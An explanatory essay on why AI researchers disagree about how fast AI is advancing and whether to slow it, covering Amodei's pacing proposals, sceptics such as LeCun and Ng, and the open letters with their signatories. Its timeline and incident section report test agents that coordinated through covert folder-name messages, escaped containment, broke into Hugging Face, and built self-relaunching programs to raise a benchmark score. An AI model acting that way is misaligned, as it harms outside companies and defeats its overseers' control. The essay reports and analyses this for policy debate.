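# Why AI researchers disagree about the pace of progress and about slowing it down

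## What the researchers disagree about

AI researchers disagree about how fast the technology is improving, how fast it will improve in the future, and whether governments and companies should deliberately slow its development. They have argued about this in public since at least 2023. The argument changed in September 2026, when the head of a leading AI company asked the whole industry, including his own firm, to slow down. Several of his competitors agreed with him, but some of the field's best-known scientists did not.

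The company head was Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to improve faster than the work of making it safe. Parekh (2026) noted in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly said yes by that evening.

Yann LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He was later chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online-teaching company Coursera,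 calls the extinction warnings science fiction. According to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, he also regards them as a publicity wave meant to shape regulation, and told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same body of work, but Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about AI's risks and LeCun is far less concerned. Scientific distinction therefore does not seem to predict which side a researcher will take. The two sides disagree partly because they are often answering different questions.

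### Four questions

Much of the public argument treats "is AI dangerous enough to slow down?" as one question. It contains at least four:

1. How fast are the capabilities of the best AI systems, meaning the things those systems can do, improving now?
2. How fast will they improve over the coming years?
3. How dangerous is that improvement?
4. Would slowing it down help?

Measurement can do much to settle how fast AI is improving now, but forecasts also need an assumption about what drives progress, and Amodei and LeCun disagree about that. Amodei thinks AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly do the work of building the next ones, and he expects that to continue unless somebody restrains it. LeCun expects gradual progress. 박 (2026) reported from Seoul, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, that LeCun argued in October that AI evolves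 step by step across many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over. He added that today's AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is important to the forecast because AI companies build AI by writing software.

Rapid progress does not by itself make AI dangerous. A fast-improving system may be well controlled, and a mediocre one can do harm if people trust it with too much. Researchers who believe AI is dangerous may also oppose slowing it down. When others proposed a pause in 2023, for example, Amodei thought it "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the failures they feared. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind once the models became worth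 studying.

People also combine views on pace and slowing down in other ways. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, was "now in sight", but he opposes a coordinated slowdown. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. A year later he signed a letter asking for a pause and told a US Senate subcommittee that AI products needed a safety review before wide release, much as new medicines do. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects rapid progress and finds Amodei's proposals too weak. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

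| | How fast now? | How fast next? | How dangerous? | Would a slowdown help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2026) | Drastically faster since summer | Faster still if unchecked | Serious, but careful building can shrink the risk | Yes, but not a general pause |
| Lifland (2026) | Fast | Fast | Existential without years more safety work | Yes, beginning with a pause |
| Zuckerberg (2025–26) | Fast | Fast, superintelligence "in sight" | Manageable by each company | A coordinated one is unnecessary |
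| LeCun (2026) | Beyond replaying known material only in mathematics and software | Gradually | Not a threat to humanity | No |
| Marcus (2022–23) | Less than the excitement suggested | Slowly, with current methods | Yes, through unreliable systems and misuse | Yes, with regulation |

Zuckerberg and LeCun both oppose a coordinated slowdown but expect AI to develop very differently. Marcus and Lifland both favour restraint, and their forecasts differ in the same way. So readers who know only that an expert opposes a slowdown can infer very little about how fast that expert thinks AI is moving.

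### Terms

Capability is what an AI system can do, and diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use. A model that can draft a sound contract has that capability even if no law firm ever buys it, and firms may take years to reorganise around something a model could do from the start. People who say that AI is moving slowly sometimes mean diffusion, and replying with test results doesn't address their claim, because the tests measure capability. From here on, "the pace of progress" refers only to capability.

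A frontier company builds the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nvidia is central to the industry because it designs the chips, but it is a supplier to the frontier companies, not one of them.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, sets the threshold at systems that design and build their own successors with little human input. Amodei instead describes a spectrum. At the mundane end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the far end, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, each model builds the next without any human taking part or understanding the process. He says AI cannot do this yet. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing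 more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems, which places its use of AI between the two ends. One can therefore believe both that AI already speeds up AI research and that full recursive self-improvement has not begun.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. No company can recall such a model once others have copies, which complicates any plan to slow frontier AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in the summer of 2026 that American companies and officials feared losing the lead to China, where open-weight models were catching up.

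A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which companies develop the most capable AI. A pause, the strongest form, is a complete but temporary stop to some kind of development. Pacing, a term used in the 2026 proposals, means adjusting speed so that safety work keeps up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described it in a post quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), saying that progress will still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Commentators often use the three words interchangeably, which can make a person appear to support something he has expressly rejected.

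### What happened between 2023 and 2026

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
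- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, and said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems.
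- 28 July 2026: employees of the leading AI companies, soon more than 1,200 of them by Axios' count, asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei published his first essay, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX and xAI backed the call.
- 15 September 2026: Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a conference in San Francisco that AI companies should run ahead as fast as they can.
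- 16 September 2026: Zuckerberg said that each company could keep its own models safe without a coordinated slowdown.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei published a second essay, with an outline for legislation.

OpenAI's disclosure did more than any of the letters to bring company heads into the argument. OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. These agents were built on unreleased models, and the test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret code. *Halloween 2026* (2026), in Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, gives the fullest short account. Agents that were stuck found they could leave messages for one another in the names of folders on an internal service that supplies software packages. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, posted more than 70,000 messages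 and files this way. They assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own task to help the group. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they gained administrator-level access to several clusters of servers and built programs that relaunched themselves after deletion. Axios names Modal Labs as a second victim and says the apparent purpose was a higher score on the test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

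Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt in the incidents and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks a group of more capable agents with the same faulty aims could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. LeCun blames bad engineering. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, adding that the sealed environments around them were leaky and the incidents were "totally preventable".

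These two positions are closer than LeCun's description of Amodei as "deluded" suggests, since Amodei also believes that careful developers can prevent such things. The crux is whether companies racing each other will build reliable containment before their agents become strong enough for a leak to matter, and the answer ought to change one of their minds. The July incident is fairly good evidence that one leading company had not built reliable containment. It is weaker evidence about how quickly the stakes will rise, which depends on the forecast.

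### What Amodei asks for

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would permanently give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. He cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and ABC News reported that OpenAI had done so too. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

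Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend). He says pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Amodei (2026) takes a firmer position in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not reach critical capabilities first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt that safe development is possible.

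This fits a little awkwardly with Anthropic's June warning, which Axios described as the first explicit call by a frontier company for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The two are compatible, since a company can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause now. But Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already told Stokel-Walker that he did not think the June call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown in any case.

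The November essay turns the idea into five principles for American law. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A "speed limit" would make companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. The government could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards were too weak for its capabilities.

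Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, it also postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these delays. If companies applied the 60 to 90 day wait to every improvement from January 2027, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive a median of about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining would cause a delay of two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide, and the estimates depend on the group's own assumptions about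 how AI accelerates research. Even so, they show that a "slowdown" can mean a delay of days or of months. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, which is longer than the American lead over China would allow, and therefore an international deal.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) likens the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop. He first understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading the November essay.

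### How the other company heads replied

Altman agreed, but with a different emphasis. Days before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI had said it would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But at the San Francisco conference, according to 张 (2026) in *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天，科技巨头们是来真的吗？*, Altman said that a company's safety commitments should not depend on whether others behave responsibly. He said OpenAI should slow down or stop if alignment, security and monitoring could not stay ahead of capability.

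The employees' letter starts from the opposite worry, that no company can slow down by itself. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company that slows down alone loses its market to the rest.

Zuckerberg disputes that description of the market. According to 张, Zuckerberg argues that people will not want agents that fail to do as they ask, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind. He would put most computing power into serving users instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, and he welcomes independent evaluators. Amodei partly agrees. He founded Anthropic on the theory that competition can reward safe practice, which he calls a race to the top, and he says he has watched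 rivals copy Anthropic's practices after losing recruits to it. But he no longer believes that this reward works fast enough on its own. Musk had supported Amodei's call, but he also described Zuckerberg's statement as cool, so his own position is unclear.

Huang went furthest, telling the conference that innovation and safety are compatible, that AI safety needs no new laws, and that a company can pause if it finds that it is losing control or that its product is unsafe. Such a pause would be voluntary and would come only after the company noticed a problem. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, reports that Huang later pressed Amodei in person there about his warnings, and also led a push to rename AI "super intelligence".

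In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition drives companies towards recklessness, and asks why the industry should then be the one to police itself.

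## What a signature, or its absence, shows

Company heads can publish essays, but most other researchers who take a public position on slowing AI do so by signing a text someone else wrote. Four such texts have drawn most of the attention. The latest, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), is a letter by employees of AI companies. The organisers requested different things and invited different people to sign, so a researcher can sign one text and not another without having changed their mind.

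| | Request | Who could sign | Organiser | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; if they won't, governments should impose a moratorium | Anyone | Future of Life Institute | More than 50,000 within two months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None, beyond treating the risk of extinction as a global priority | AI scientists and other notable people | Center for AI Safety | More than 350 at launch |
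| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support | Anyone | Future of Life Institute | More than 800 at launch, later more than 100,000 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, two nonprofits | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August |

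*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives the total for the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, interviewed some of the letter's early signatories. Weeks before publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry, so experts are at the top of the list of signatories and members of the general public make up the rest. The online form also accepted false signatures, including one for LeCun, who had to announce that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise.

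The Center for AI Safety was stricter about who could sign its statement. Its staff checked work email addresses and published only the names of people they thought prominent enough, which kept the list short. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, though none of them had signed the pause letter about ten weeks earlier. Agreeing that a risk is serious commits the head of an AI company to far less than agreeing to stop training models for half a year, and that probably explains the difference better than a sudden increase in worry.

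### From a halt to an option

The employees who signed in 2026 made a more cautious request than the 2023 signatories. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society "may need the option to buy time". Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to help develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not specify what those tools would be.

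The letter does not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* the day after the letter was published. Other journalists missed this distinction. ABC7 New York ran a CNN wire story the same day under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The 2025 statement went further than the 2023 pause letter, since it sought a ban with no fixed end, so the requests have not softened steadily over time. Their strength seems to depend more on whom the organisers wanted to recruit. Organisers can demand a prohibition in a text for the general public, but if they want the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta to sign, they have to write something those scientists can endorse while continuing to work there.

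The blogger thezvi defends this bargain in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thinks the letter says nearly as much as it could have while still attracting those signatories. In his view, the drafters managed this by separating preparation from action, writing "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and leaving the worst dangers vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a probable cause of human extinction, went through the text clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. thezvi also prefers that sentence, but thinks far fewer people would have signed a letter containing the word "stop".

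Weaker wording probably attracts more signatories, but it also makes each signature less informative about the signer's views. Some signatories left comments, and their views differ widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down in case it becomes so. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thinks pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, calls deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is afraid of every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

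All five signed the same sentence. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". The comments can't show how common that view is, because only people with something to add wrote one. A signature does show that the signatory thinks a dangerous acceleration is a real possibility and would like governments to prepare for it. This partly answers the second and third of the four questions that divide researchers, and hardly answers the fourth.

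### The July 2026 list

akrolsmir, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on the evening of 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24 percent) are anonymous and 70 (6 percent) left a comment. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, nearly half, and its chief executive had also signed. Another 330 worked for OpenAI, 191 for Google, 62 for Meta and 18 elsewhere. thezvi noticed that SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing.

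The number of signatures kept rising. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* counted 1,293 names two days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 on 2 August. The later signatories included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence; neither is in the first-day copy. Notebookcheck is slightly unreliable here, since it attributes Dawn Song's comment to Sutskever, but Willison also lists Sutskever.

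Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whom thezvi quotes, estimated the share of eligible staff who had signed by dividing the evening's totals by the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind, or about 4 percent overall. The main weakness is the LinkedIn figures. The one for Anthropic seems reliable, since it is close to the end-of-September figure that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes from the company's registration filing. The one for OpenAI looks far too high. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI*, an organisation chart for The Information updated in mid-July, puts the staff at roughly 4,500, less than half the LinkedIn number.

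| | Signatories in the first-day copy | Headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July) | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | 533 | about 5,300 (filing, September) | 10.1% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 4,500 (Palazzolo, July) | 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, DeepMind only, July) | 1.9% |

Palazzolo's figure may be out of date. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 during the year. If hiring went as planned, the company had roughly 6,000 employees by late July, and about 5.5 percent of them signed on the first day.

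DeepMind's headcount is too small a denominator for the Google row, because the signatories include people from Google Cloud and from ordinary software teams. Google as a whole employs well over 100,000 people, and the share of them who signed is below 0.2 percent. The same goes for Meta. The organisers also did not restrict the letter to scientists, and recruiters, account executives, a labour economist and a content producer all signed. The share among senior researchers was probably much higher than among all staff, as thezvi also believes, but nobody has counted it.

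Roughly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed on the first day, perhaps 3 to 7 percent of OpenAI's, and at most about 2 percent of Google's. The Anthropic figure is the most instructive, because around nine in ten employees did not sign even though the company endorsed the letter, its chief executive signed it, and the request matched what the company had been arguing since June. Some of those employees surely disagree with the company, but it is hard to believe nearly all do.

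### Why people signed in 2023

Struckman and Kupiec asked whether people who signed the pause letter agreed with it. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and added nearly all the early signatories from MIT because a message from a fellow student would at least reach them. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, about a quarter. Twenty-one people gave interviews, and others filled in a form.

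The interviews were meant to last half an hour and covered the letter, how far the person agreed with it, the state of AI and hopes for its future. The longer form had twenty items. Some were open questions, such as why respondents had signed and what outcome they wanted. For others, respondents rated statements from 1 to 5, including "I believe that an AI Moratorium is necessary" and a separate statement that one will happen.

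Hardly anyone who signed the letter expected a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory really did. Several signatories rejected much of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

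They signed because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to hear them. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Others were addressing regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. The largest hope was for public attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been content with that even if the moratorium failed.

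The main fear in the letter was that people would lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, with humanity's survival at stake. Struckman and Kupiec report that a few of their contributors shared this focus on existential risk, while many were far more preoccupied with present problems. To characterise the group, they quote one signatory who did not envision "the apocalyptic scenario". James Koppel, a software researcher and one of the few, argued that even a 1 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it. The others talked about misinformation, fraud, weapons, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), complained that no civil engineer would build a new kind of bridge and just let the public try it.

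The signatories the students heard from did all agree that AI was developing too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the free market.

This was a paper for a university course, and its sample is small and lopsided. People with reservations may have been more eager than others to explain themselves, so the proportions could be far off. The paper is much better evidence that people sign letters they substantially disagree with. Vardi and Baeza-Yates said they had done so, and the interviewees approved how the paper represented them. It is therefore a mistake to treat all 50,000 signatures as votes for a six-month pause or as predictions of catastrophe.

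### Why names are missing

Many well-known researchers could not have signed the 2026 letter. Hinton and Bengio do not work for a frontier company, so their absence means nothing, and both had signed the much stronger superintelligence statement the year before. Soares and thezvi were also outsiders, although thezvi endorsed the full text. But the first-day copy also includes people from small organisations such as Imbue and EleutherAI, so it is unclear whether the organisers would have accepted LeCun, who runs his own company. An eligible researcher may also never receive an invitation when a letter circulates privately before publication.

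One AI researcher did not sign the letter because he was on vacation while it was circulating. In *We Should Slow Down*, he regrets missing it and says he is "categorically in favor". He expects enormous technological progress in a very short time, fears that society will not cope, and sees government as the only mechanism that could slow it. His position is firmer than that of Hadfield or Sawyer, who both signed.

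Some people support a letter's request but object to the text around it. In a 2023 online discussion of the pause letter, one participant favored a six-month pause but declined to sign. The letter called for safety protocols that would make advanced systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and he did not believe anyone knew how to write them. If companies later adopted some protocols and declared their systems safe, he would have endorsed, by signing, the claim that such protocols were possible. He also distrusted the threat of a government moratorium. When somebody pointed out that the letter said "at least" six months, he conceded that he had misread that line, slept on it, and still did not sign. He agreed with the letter's central request more than Vardi did, but he thought signing meant vouching for the letter's wording, whereas Vardi signed to join a public alarm.

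Companies can have the same difficulty. Four days before the employees' letter, Microsoft and others published a letter in defence of open-weight models, which 235 companies signed, with OpenAI joining later. Anthropic did not sign, which might have suggested that it wanted such models banned. According to Willison, it published its own position three days later, saying that it had never advocated a ban. One point of conflict was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The letter's drafters defended it as a normal technique, while Anthropic wanted a crackdown on its industrial-scale use.

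People may also decline to sign because a request is too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares' institute, wrote in Time in March 2023 that he had not signed the pause letter because it understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing and respected those who had signed. LeCun, who thinks the whole worry is misconceived, didn't sign either, so a list of signatories can't distinguish his view from Yudkowsky's.

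Some people stay quiet because of their jobs. Hinton was still at Google when the pause letter came out. He told the New York Times that May that he had not signed because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left. By the end of the month he had resigned and signed the extinction statement. He described his earlier silence as reticence, not fear of punishment, and a clear case of someone refusing to sign for fear of dismissal is harder to find. The 267 anonymous entries on the 2026 list are indirect evidence at best, since those people wanted to be counted but may have hidden their names from managers, colleagues, customers or strangers on the internet. A pseudonym doesn't always show that the signer wanted to hide his name. The OpenAI employee known as roon says he signed with his real name and the organisers used his pseudonym because they thought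 it was cooler.

Some people don't sign because they disagree. Zuckerberg is the clearest example from 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was about timing, and it lapsed as the models improved. LeCun objected to the premise, and still does. So even when someone doesn't sign because they disagree, the missing name doesn't show what they disagree with.

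### How much to infer

Simple arithmetic shows that a missing signature is weak evidence of opposition. Suppose that, of the people eligible to sign a letter, a share *p* support its request and a share *s* sign it. Suppose also that no opponent signs, which makes a missing signature as informative as it can be. Among the people who did not sign, the share of supporters is then (*p* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

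About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed. If half the staff support the request, a randomly chosen employee has a 50 percent chance of being a supporter, which falls to 44 percent if their name isn't on the list. At Google, where about 2 percent signed, the same assumption gives a drop from 50 to 49 percent. The assumed level of support is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. When few people sign, a missing name is weak evidence about whether someone supports the request, and it is no evidence at all if that person wasn't eligible to sign.

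A missing signature is stronger evidence that someone is not a supporter when nearly every supporter would have signed. If the organisers had personally approached a group of senior scientists, half of them supporters, and 40 percent of the group had signed, then by the same formula the chance that a non-signatory was a supporter would be only 17 percent. People who point to a famous name missing from a list have this situation in mind. To draw that conclusion, they need to know that the person received the request, had time to answer, and was free to answer publicly.

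The absence of a person's signature doesn't necessarily mean they disagree with the letter. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the senior signatories listed at the top of the first-day copy. Yet OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Axios reported that Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Stephanie Chan, a Google signatory, cited Hassabis as a prominent supporter of being able to slow down. Both men backed Amodei's call in September.

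Struckman and Kupiec also spoke to Yu-Ting Kuo, a recently retired Microsoft vice president who had not signed the pause letter. He regretted that his team had released facial recognition software without considering that governments might use it against their citizens, and he agreed wholeheartedly that computer science needed a more cautious culture. He shared many of the signatories' concerns, but no one could tell that from the list of signatures.

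## The case that AI is less advanced or less dangerous than claimed

Many researchers who reject the alarm about AI have explained their reasons in interviews and essays. Four arguments come up repeatedly, and a person can accept one and reject the others. For instance, LeCun thinks today's AI is fundamentally limited, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to keep improving quickly but doubt that society will change at the same speed.

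### Language models and the physical world

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and most of today's leading systems grew out of this method. LeCun thinks it is the wrong foundation. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system that learns from recorded information can reproduce and rearrange what people have recorded, but it doesn't come to understand the physical world.
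2. Without that understanding, it can't cope with situations nobody has recorded.
3. Today's leading systems learn mainly from recorded information.
4. So, outside mathematics and software, they mostly replay what people already know, and they are not clever enough to control humanity.

LeCun wants to replace large language models with systems built around a world model, which predicts what will happen next in the system's surroundings. In Seoul, he said future robots should be able to do things they never trained for, by anticipating the next action as a person does, 박 reported. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his new company is building world models for industry.

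LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that compresses what it observes, such as video, into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable detail, such as how each leaf on a tree moves. Part of the system, called the world model, takes that description and a possible action and predicts the description of what would follow. To decide what to do, the system tries out sequences of actions inside the model, scores the predicted results against its objective, and carries out the best sequence. A robot clearing a table could use the model to predict that pulling the cloth would break the glasses, even if it had never pulled a tablecloth or read about doing so.

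LeCun is probably right that AI's physical competence is still far behind. Even people who expect superintelligence soon grant much of this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030, but he thinks current models are worse than humans at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar reward, but can't be his video editor.

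The claim that models mostly replay recorded knowledge has held up less well. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists results from a single week in November. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of computation. LeCun's exception for mathematics covers these results, but two others from that week fall at least partly outside it. A Stanford physicist posted a proposal about quantum gravity after months of work with GPT-6 Astra, and a historian used an OpenAI model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes.

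The sketchbook is a better test than the physics proposal, which is heavily mathematical and had a human expert guiding it. The model drew on recorded knowledge, as a human historian would have, but the attribution itself was not on record, so "replaying" seems too weak a word for what it did. But neither case required a model to handle an unfamiliar physical situation, so neither refutes LeCun's point about the physical world.

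The best reply to LeCun is that AI could become dangerous without first understanding the physical world. He exempts mathematics and software, the skills an AI most needs to do AI research or break into computers. Patel expects systems that are narrowly good at AI research to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, and to produce generally capable successors. If LeCun is right that human-level intelligence needs world models, automated researchers might build those too. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that humans could have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. To rebut this argument, LeCun would have to show that AI research itself demands the kind of understanding he thinks language models lack, which is much harder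 than showing that they can't do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

### Accidents that engineers could have prevented

LeCun and Ng both think that the field should treat AI's failures as engineering problems. LeCun applies this to the July break-in at Hugging Face:

1. The agents got out because OpenAI had built leaky containment and supervised it badly.
2. Competent engineers know how to avoid both faults.
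3. So the incident is evidence of poor engineering at OpenAI, and no reason to fear AI in general.

He told his audience in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. Forlini notes that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley and now at the French research institute Inria, has a related complaint about the people who raise the alarm. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and described many young staff at AI companies as naive people who aren't really engineers and have never worked on disciplined product development.

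Someone can accept nearly all of this and still be worried. Forlini mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who also thinks AI companies are bad at cybersecurity, and who considers this one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". Jordan's description, if accurate, isn't reassuring either, because the people in charge may fail to prevent the next accident even if competent people could have prevented the last one.

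The comparison with aircraft also depends heavily on the words "with proper safety standards". Flying became safe because regulators certified aircraft and independent investigators studied crashes for decades. Unlike a jet, an agent rewarded for a high score may search for gaps in its containment. A more capable agent will find gaps that a weaker one missed, so containment that worked for last year's model may not work for a newer one.

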